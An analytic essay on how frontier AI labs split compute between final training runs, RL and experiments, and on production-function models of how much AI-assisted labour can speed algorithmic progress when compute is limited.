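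Even an accurate forecast of pre-training loss isn't enough to predict how capable the finished model will be. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Kaplan uses these models to illustrate how much RL can add after pre-training. Labs need separate experiments for the RL stage.

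A large run can also go as planned and still produce a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. Suppose a $400 million run has a 30% chance of disappointing, and a $40 million trial would reduce that to 10%. The trial would save $80 million on average, twice its cost, not counting the months of chip time lost to a failed run.

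### Why runs don't last longer

A lab could make a final run bigger without using more chips by training for a year or two, but hardware improves so quickly that a very long run can finish after an equally large one that starts later. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a run would take 20 months on today's largest cluster, a lab that waits seven months for a cluster twice as large could complete it in ten months and finish three months earlier.

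For a shorter run, waiting takes more time than it saves. The break-even length is the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about ten months here. If better training methods also halved the compute required every seven months, the limit would be about five months. GPT-4.5 probably took between three and five and a half months to train. This calculation assumes that a lab can always get a cluster of record size. Many can't, and a lab with slower access to new chips has less reason to wait.

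Competition shortens runs further. A lab that spends a year training one model can't offer customers anything from that run until it ends, and its rivals keep improving their models in the meantime.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend. At 35% utilisation, that would have occupied 100,000 H100s for about 11 months. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, even though its spending on R&D compute was rising.

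Before about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around that time, researchers developed new methods for reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a lab cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough, comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

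OpenAI could have used the new post-training methods on GPT-4.5, or scaled them up on a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the time, the experiment compute or the data. Scaling post-training takes many trials, which are slower and more expensive on larger models. It also requires people to design and collect high-quality tasks and examples. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, though OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

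A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a small one.

Epoch AI worked all this out from the outside, and the reasons it gives for OpenAI's choice are partly guesswork. But later figures support the claim that post-training had become the better investment. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the pre-training losses that OpenAI published and the scores that Anthropic measured:

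| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's better pre-training raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no improvement in loss. These figures don't include the compute used for each model, so they can't confirm the tenfold saving.

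If GPT-5's final run cost less than the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it took less than about 4.3% of the $9 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Final runs for OpenAI's other 2025 releases would add to that share. The largest run probably shrank while spending on R&D compute grew by about $4 billion, so all of the increase must have gone to experiments and to other, mostly smaller, final runs.

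GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown in training compute growth. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a 56-fold increase over that time. Some labs trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these weren't clearly better than their competitors.

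### What makes final runs grow again

RL was cheap to scale while it was a small part of the training run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training stage would cost $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. It would then cost more than most pre-training runs, and tripling its compute would nearly triple the cost of the whole model. Once a method works reliably, a lab has good reason to pay for a larger run, but it can no longer get large gains for a few million dollars.

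New clusters also make larger runs possible. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025). Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. He notes that larger data centres increase the size and number of both experiments and final runs, so they need not change the split. The largest site's capacity, doubling every seven months, grows about 3.3-fold a year, while OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled in 2025. A run that fills the largest site may therefore use no larger a share of a lab's chips than before.

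Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned to scale post-training, but warned that shortages of good data and RL tasks could prevent this.

The prediction was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that it was the company's largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for pre-training. The site's Nvidia chips are newer than the H100, and each has about two and a half times its peak 16-bit speed. At the same utilisation, 100,000 of them would need only a month to match the midpoint compute estimate for GPT-4.5.

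The reason Epoch AI gave is harder to check, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the compute used for each. The known chip count is for pre-training, so OpenAI didn't put all the extra compute into RL.

Even this much larger run may have taken a small share of R&D compute. OpenAI hasn't said how long pre-training lasted, but four months on 100,000 of the newer chips would be about 730 million H100-equivalent hours, which would cost $1.5 billion at $2 per hour. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 went to R&D, pre-training would be 6% of that half, compared with about 8% for GPT-4.5 in 2024. The 6% excludes the cost of RL and of OpenAI's other releases.

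### What 10²⁶ operations cost

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, and many were trained with considerably less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified that the FLOP figure includes post-training.

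Kaplan attributes the small runs to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even without slowing its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models their safety rules cover, and Anthropic has wanted since June 2026 to lower it to 10²⁵. But the disclosure is consistent with what the company said earlier. In a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

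In a comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, outside analyst Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate of the compute Anthropic used to initially train its Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks the run may have needed the computing power of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000.

To turn 10²⁶ FLOP into money, take an H100 at its 16-bit peak and a price of $2 an hour. At 35% utilisation, which is plausible for pre-training,

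10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million chip-hours ≈ $160 million

At 5% utilisation, which is possible in RL, the same number of operations takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs $1.1 billion. A real run mixes the two. The table compares the cost with Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, on the assumption that half of that bill was for R&D.

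| Operations done in RL | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the whole bill | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | 1.8% | 4% |
| 20% | $350 million | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | $640 million | 7% | 14% |
| All | $1.1 billion | 13% | 25% |

The last row is an upper extreme, since no lab skips pre-training. Most of the uncertainty comes from RL. Moving a fifth of the operations from pre-training to RL more than doubles the cost without changing the total number of operations. Anthropic's other chips also differ from the H100 in price and speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve the cost of pre-training.

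These shares are for one run, but Anthropic released several models in the period. If it trained three separate base models at the full 10²⁶ FLOP, with a fifth of the operations in RL, they would cost about $1.1 billion in total, or 24% of R&D compute. The share would be 11% with no RL and 43% with half the operations in RL. Many of the actual runs were smaller, and some models may share a base. Mythos Preview and Fable 5, for example, had the same pre-training loss of 0.250. Final runs therefore probably took a minority of Anthropic's R&D compute, but the FLOP limit alone can't establish that, because the share also depends on the number of runs and how much RL they used.

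The largest models could also be exceptions, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the releases. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $480 million at 35% utilisation, about 11% of the half-year's R&D compute under the same assumption.

The statement doesn't cover unreleased models either. Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The latest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. For now, the training of all three counts as experiment compute.

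Anthropic's next frontier training run could take a much larger share. The company has postponed pre-training by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. Nesov guesses that the run will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $2.4 billion at 35% utilisation. If Anthropic keeps spending at its third-quarter rate and half of that spending goes to R&D, the run would take about a quarter of its R&D compute over six months.

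## How many extra experiments the available compute could hold

If AI tools let researchers write more experiments, the lab needs chips to run them. Headroom is how much a lab could increase its experiment compute to run these extra experiments. The small share of compute that goes to final training runs supports two very different views of how much headroom labs have.

Optimists argue that labs already have plenty of compute for extra experiments. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion on experiment compute in 2024, nine times what it spent on final training runs, and researchers can move chips from worse ideas to better ones. Pessimists argue that those chips are already running experiments, so a lab with this split that wants to run more can draw only on the tenth of its R&D compute used for final runs. Similarly, O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute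 limits* that faster coding just shifts the constraint to hardware.

Both views are partly right, because a larger pool of proposed experiments lets a lab run better ones but not more of them. Suppose researchers write 100 experiments a month, the lab has chips for all 100, and 5 lead to an improvement. With AI tools they write 400, of which 20 would work, but running all 400 would take four times the chips. If nobody can tell which would work, the lab runs 100 at random and still finds about 5. If researchers can recognise half of the failures in advance, 210 candidates remain, including all 20 good ones, and 100 runs find about 9 or 10. This estimate is generous, since researchers presumably test their best ideas first, which would make the extra 300 worse.

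### Taking chips from final runs and customers

The most that a lab could gain by moving its existing chips depends on two shares:

maximum headroom = 1 / (R&D share of all compute × (1 − final-run share of R&D))

The table applies this to OpenAI in 2024, using three figures for its inference spending, and to a lab that splits its compute equally between research and serving customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025.

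| Case | Experiments' share of all compute | Growth if the lab cancels every final run | Growth if it also stops serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, inference at $1.8 billion | 66% | 1.11-fold | 1.51-fold |
| The same, inference at $2 billion | 64% | 1.11-fold | 1.56-fold |
| The same, inference at $3.8 billion | 51% | 1.11-fold | 1.95-fold |
| Even split, final runs a tenth of R&D | 45% | 1.11-fold | 2.2-fold |
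| Even split, final runs a quarter of R&D | 37.5% | 1.33-fold | 2.7-fold |

No lab would move all its compute to experiments, since it would then have no new models and no revenue. If a lab used 45% of its compute for experiments, 5% for final training runs and 50% for serving customers, halving the final runs and moving a fifth of the customer chips to experiments would raise the experiment share to 57.5%, a 1.28-fold increase.

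AI uplift could be much larger than that. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, mentions a fourfold gain in staff productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that this means staff work four times as fast, and tentatively puts the true speed-up at about 1.55 times. It also complains that Anthropic didn't explain what its employee survey asked.

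If staff had written four times as many experiments of the same size, OpenAI would have needed $18 billion of experiment compute in 2024, more than two and a half times its total compute bill. Even with 1.55 times as many, the extra experiments would have needed slightly more compute than all its final runs and inference combined, if inference cost $1.8 billion.

Moving chips from other uses could quadruple the compute for experiments only at a lab where experiments use a quarter of the total or less. Anthropic may have been such a lab in the second quarter of 2026. If its gross margin was 60%, only 17% of its compute was left for R&D, but the other 83% served customers whose payments were also funding the chips.

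### What new chips add

New chips provide far more compute for experiments than reallocation does. If experiments keep the same share of a lab's compute, they get four times as much in 12 months at Anthropic's growth rate of fourfold a year, and in 15 months at OpenAI's threefold rate. The 1.28-fold gain from reallocation described above equals two or three months of such growth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

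However, research compute doesn't always grow as fast as total compute. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute probably rose only about 1.8-fold in 2025, and at that rate it would take well over two years to quadruple. But computing power grew faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled that year, so R&D's computing power would have roughly tripled even if its share fell from 74% to 50%.

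Final runs could also take more of the new chips. Epoch AI expects larger clusters to take longer to build, which would slow the growth of labs' total compute. For a year or two, labs could still make their training runs five times larger each year by giving them a bigger share of that compute. Suppose R&D compute triples every year, and final runs start at a tenth of it and grow fivefold each year. After two years, final runs would take 28% of R&D compute, and experiment compute would have grown 7.2-fold, compared with ninefold if the shares had stayed constant. After another two years at those rates, final runs would take more than three quarters of R&D compute.

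Staff output may also keep rising. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This fourfold rise is in one unusual kind of work on one product, so it is weak evidence of how many experiments researchers write. But if researchers' output did quadruple every year, a lab whose compute grew at the same rate would only just keep up.

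### How the count depends on size

The calculations so far treat every experiment as the same size. The next table shows how many runs of different sizes $4.5 billion would buy, assuming that GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million and that smaller runs use chips just as efficiently.

| Size compared with GPT-4.5 | Cost of one run | Runs for $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | $400 million | 11 |
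| 1/10 | $40 million | 110 |
| 1/100 | $4 million | 1,100 |
| 1/1,000 | $400,000 | 11,000 |
| 1/10,000 | $40,000 | 110,000 |

Even a run at one percent of GPT-4.5's size is substantial. It takes about 1.85 million chip-hours, more than pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo did.

A lab can therefore add many small experiments with little extra compute. On the Japanese cluster described in *SAKURAONE*, small jobs were 86% of all jobs. Running four times as many of them would multiply the total number of jobs by 3.6 and use less than 15% more chip time. A frontier lab's mix of jobs could differ considerably, but if it is similar, cancelling final runs would free most of the compute needed for those extra small jobs. It would not free enough to run four times as many large trials.

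The size of a large trial also grows with the size of final runs. If OpenAI spends half of its planned $50 billion on R&D in 2026 and a tenth of that half on final runs, it will have $22.5 billion for experiments, five times as much as in 2024. But pre-training GPT-6 Astra may have cost about $1.5 billion, assuming it took four months. At that cost, $22.5 billion would buy 15 runs, only a third more than the 11 runs of GPT-4.5's size that the 2024 experiment budget could have bought. In 2025, when the final run was smaller, the experiment budget of about $8 billion would have bought at least 20 runs the size of GPT-5's.

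*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a lab with fixed compute can still run more and more experiments. When training methods become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that better methods don't increase the number of experiments a lab can run close to the size of the largest training runs, say at 1% of its compute each, and that this is the number that matters.

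Forethought answers that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. Yet algorithms haven't improved more slowly, as they should have if the number of these experiments were the limit. This is good evidence that the world's total isn't the limit. It is weaker evidence about a single lab, since the leading developers increased their experiment budgets along with their final runs and may each run about as many near-frontier experiments as before.

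### Methods that help only at large scale

A lab can replace 11 large runs with 1,100 small ones only if the small runs' results hold at full size. Researchers measure a method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the gain is 2 at every size, one small trial is enough to measure it.

For some methods, the gain grows with compute. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its gain rises by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 7.6, meaning the old method would need 7.6 times as much compute to get the same result. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method needs more than twice as much compute as the old one, so a lab that ran only trials of that size would reject it.

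Reinforcement learning is probably one such method, because a model that almost never succeeds can learn very little from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites findings that small models stop improving under RL at a much lower level than large ones, though nobody has measured cleanly how the gain depends on compute. Conversely, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that removing poor text from training data helps small runs but harms large enough ones.

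Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how much of past progress came from methods like these. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

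The team then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for training budgets in 2023:

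| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the analysis | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For example, the newer, better rule for balancing model size and data gives results similar to the old rule's at the sizes where researchers devised the old one, but the results differ more as runs grow.

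The figures are rough. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the team extrapolated a very long way. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930. The team also didn't run tests on training data, and its analysis stops before reasoning models. But when the team varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total.

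Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much scale matters. They assume a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Testing such designs also takes a lot of compute. Researchers running separate experiments for Epoch AI left out a full mixture-of-experts model because they didn't have enough.

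So thousands of extra small trials may miss the most valuable methods. A lab can reduce this risk by testing a method at several small sizes to see whether the gain grows. Trials at 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 of full size together use only 43% more compute than the 1/100 trial alone, though the lab still has to extrapolate to full size.

Davidson argues that scale-dependence slows progress on fixed chips less than these results suggest. Comparing today's models with LSTMs credits the Transformer with gains that came from years of growth in compute, but labs probably compare new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier. In his invented example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the lab records a 3.3-fold gain. If the lab had trained the 2026 model with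 only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. Most of the improvement would therefore remain on fixed compute, as a 2.5-fold gain.

The difference would still compound, since over three years an annual gain of 3.3 times multiplies to about 37 times and a gain of 2.5 times to about 16. Davidson is also guessing how labs measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Even if he is right about the size of the gains, a lab must first identify the methods that produce them, which may take large trials.

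### Making experiments cheaper

A lab can also fit in more experiments by using less compute for each. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and better allocation of resources among the likely gains. AI tools could help with all three.

Stopping weak trials early could save the most. Suppose a lab starts 100 trials, drops the worse half after a tenth of the run, drops half of the rest after three tenths, and finishes the remaining 25. The compute, measured in complete trials, is

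100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.7 = 37.5

The lab can test 100 ideas with the compute that 37.5 would otherwise need, or 2.7 times as many per chip-hour. But some good methods start slowly, and the lab would miss them.

More efficient code also makes room for more experiments. If engineers raise the utilisation of experiments from 20% to 30%, each chip-hour does 1.5 times as much work. Preventing failures would help less. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute for Kyutai's Moshi, so eliminating them would have made room for about a sixth more experiments. Cancelling the final versions would have made room for even fewer, since they took less than 4% of the compute.

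Moderate savings could together let the same chips run about 2.3 times as many experiments, if early stopping works for half of the experiment compute, utilisation rises from 20% to 30%, and half of the failures disappear. The 1.28-fold reallocation would raise this to about three times, and about three more months of growth in compute would raise it to four. These savings are assumptions, because nobody has published measurements of them at a frontier lab. A lab that already tunes its code and stops weak runs would gain less.

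An experiment can use fewer chip-hours and still take just as long to produce results. A trial at one percent of GPT-4.5's size takes about 12 days on 6,300 H100s. If a researcher needs four days to write it, writing and running it takes 16 days. Writing it four times as fast, in one day, shortens the total to 13 days. The researcher could use the time saved to prepare other trials, and the lab could run them in parallel if it had enough chips. But a trial that builds on the first result would have to wait for it.

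### The chips that coding agents use

Coding agents also need chips, and no public data separates the compute that runs a lab's agents from the compute that runs the experiments they write.

The compute used by coding agents matters more when experiments are small. Suppose an agent uses $1,000 of compute to write an experiment, fix its bugs and analyse the result. That is negligible for a $4 million trial and 2.5% of the cost of a $40,000 one. A trial at a millionth of GPT-4.5's size costs $400, which is less than the agent's compute. If a lab responds to cheap coding by running huge numbers of tiny trials, a large part of its compute could go to the agents.

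OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. If agents took 1% of a lab's R&D compute and their use kept doubling monthly, they would take 64% after six months. Growth that fast can't continue for long unless agents come to need much less compute for the same work. Epoch AI valued this use at customer prices. The compute itself costs less, at most 40 cents per dollar of that value if the gross margin is 60%.

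Agents could easily use more compute than a lab could recover from its final runs. At a lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, final runs take 5% of all compute, and experiments and agents share 45%. If agents take a fifth of that share, they use 9% of the lab's compute, which is more than the lab would free by cancelling every final run. The lab could still run as many experiments as before if the agents made each one use a fifth less compute, for example by writing more efficient code or finding bugs before a run starts.

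Agents may also need less compute for the same work as models improve. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research in which AI does a growing share of the tasks while the number of chips stays fixed. In this model, progress can keep accelerating only if AI both learns to do new research tasks and produces more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. The estimates suggest that AI is learning new tasks fast enough, but whether its efficiency is improving fast enough is "on the knife-edge". The rate of efficiency improvement is also the largest source of uncertainty in the result.

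## How much faster progress gets when experiments are limited

A lab's research can speed up even if its experiment compute grows more slowly than its researchers' output, because researchers with more time can choose and design experiments better. The size of the speed-up depends on how well extra labour makes up for missing compute. Researchers estimate the speed-up with a production function, a formula that uses a lab's research labour and experiment compute to calculate how quickly it finds better algorithms and training methods.

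### When labour can partly replace compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses this formula:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is expressed as a multiple of its starting value, so all three begin at 1. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. Because the exponents add up to 1, quadrupling both inputs quadruples the pace. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies the pace by 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

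The table combines four times as much labour with the extra compute a hypothetical lab could get by moving chips. The lab splits its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, and uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs.

| Experiment compute | Pace of research with fourfold labour |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| 1.11-fold (no final runs) | 2.2 times |
| 1.28-fold (half the final runs, a fifth of customers' chips) | 2.4 times |
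| 2.2-fold (every chip runs experiments) | 3.1 times |
| Fourfold | 4 times |

Cancelling every final run would therefore raise the pace by only about 5%.

Fourfold labour in this formula means everyone at the lab does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. The formula gives the pace of progress just after the inputs change. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the pace would fall back over time unless labour or compute kept growing faster than before.

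Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. With compute unchanged, four times as much labour would make progress 2.6 times as fast under the first pair and 1.5 times as fast under the second. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than research does, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to research and one third to larger runs. If fourfold labour makes research 2.1 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3).

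### When labour replaces compute poorly

A Cobb-Douglas function has no upper limit. With enough labour, the pace can reach any level on the same chips. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity form, lets researchers vary how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a lab that spends its money well would then increase its compute per worker. Writing σ for the elasticity, the formula is

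pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

pace = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

The arithmetic is the same as for a job that takes 55 minutes of work and 45 minutes of waiting. Doing the work four times as fast shortens the job from 100 minutes to about 59, which makes the whole job 1.7 times as fast. Even instant work would leave 45 minutes of waiting, so the job can never get more than about 2.2 times as fast.

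The next table keeps experiment compute fixed and uses the same weights throughout. Its top row uses an estimate from lab data described below.

| Elasticity | Fourfold labour | Tenfold labour | 100-fold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 41 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
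| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If AI multiplies labour fourfold, the choice of elasticity changes the result only moderately, unless the elasticity is close to zero. Greenblatt's uncertainty about the exponents changes the result about as much. The elasticity matters far more if AI multiplies labour a hundredfold.

Extra chips are also more valuable when labour substitutes poorly for compute. With four times as much labour, increasing experiment compute 2.2-fold raises the pace of progress by 43% in the Cobb-Douglas form and by 72%, from 1.7 to 2.9, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

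Some models leave out one of the inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so AI uplift adds nothing. In their model, halving the growth of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and an appendix adds labour in Cobb-Douglas form. GovAI's model of AI research instead examines when AI can replace human researchers and ignores the possibility that experiments limit progress. Its finding that progress might keep accelerating on fixed chips therefore holds only if experiments don't limit progress.

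### Setting the weights from spending

The weight of each input can also be roughly estimated from a lab's spending. Suppose a lab spends $33 million on researchers and $67 million on experiment compute. One percent more labour costs $0.33 million, and one percent more compute costs $0.67 million. If the lab divides its money well, it can't gain by moving a dollar from one to the other, so one percent more compute must speed up progress about twice as much as one percent more labour. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponents are then the spending shares, 0.33 and 0.67.

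Ho and Whitfill use this method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending, with a central value of 67%. At 67%, quadrupling labour makes research 1.6 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times in Greenblatt's version. Across the full range, the speedup is 1.4 to 1.8 times.

The method assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the current price. Labs couldn't do this in 2026, because chips were scarce. When a lab can't buy all the compute it wants at the current price, it gets more from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of wages, so compute's share of spending understates how much compute matters. A shortage of top researchers makes that share overstate it. Davidson, writing for Forethought, notes that labs pay very high salaries for top researchers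 while their researchers ask for more compute. He takes this as evidence that neither input is the sole bottleneck, and weights the two equally.

Estimates of compute's share of research spending also need to include everything research staff are paid. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion on experiment compute in 2024, and the investor documents listed $700 million for salaries. With those figures, compute's share would be 87%, and four times as much labour would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. But employees also receive company stock. OpenAI's audited R&D costs were $7.81 billion, which leaves about $2.3 billion after $5 billion for compute and $500 million for data. If all of that went to research staff, compute's share would be 66%, almost exactly Ho and Whitfill's central value. The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic because Epoch AI couldn't separate the company's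 staff costs from its other spending, although it could for MiniMax and Z.ai.

Even accurate spending shares don't quite measure the labour exponent in Greenblatt's formula. Wages reflect how much a lab values additional employees, whereas AI uplift in the formula makes existing employees faster. Greenblatt considers extra speed much more valuable than extra staff, so an exponent of 0.55 for labour could be right even if labs spend only a third of their research money on staff.

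The shares are also reliable only for small changes, unless the elasticity is exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, the first 1% increase in labour speeds up progress by 0.55%. Once labour has quadrupled, another 1% speeds it up by only 0.23%.

### What lab data show about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of research compute. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, a high elasticity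 would mean that labs bought much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

They tested two versions of the model, which gave very different answers:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The estimated elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

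Both versions are meant to explain why compute took a growing share of research spending. If researchers need compute, labs appear to have substituted it easily for staff, because the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages and labs moved their spending towards compute. But a near-frontier experiment has to grow with the largest training runs. If operations become ten times cheaper while those runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of frontier size costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such experiments rose faster than wages. If labs could easily have used staff instead, they would have moved their spending towards staff, but they moved it towards compute.

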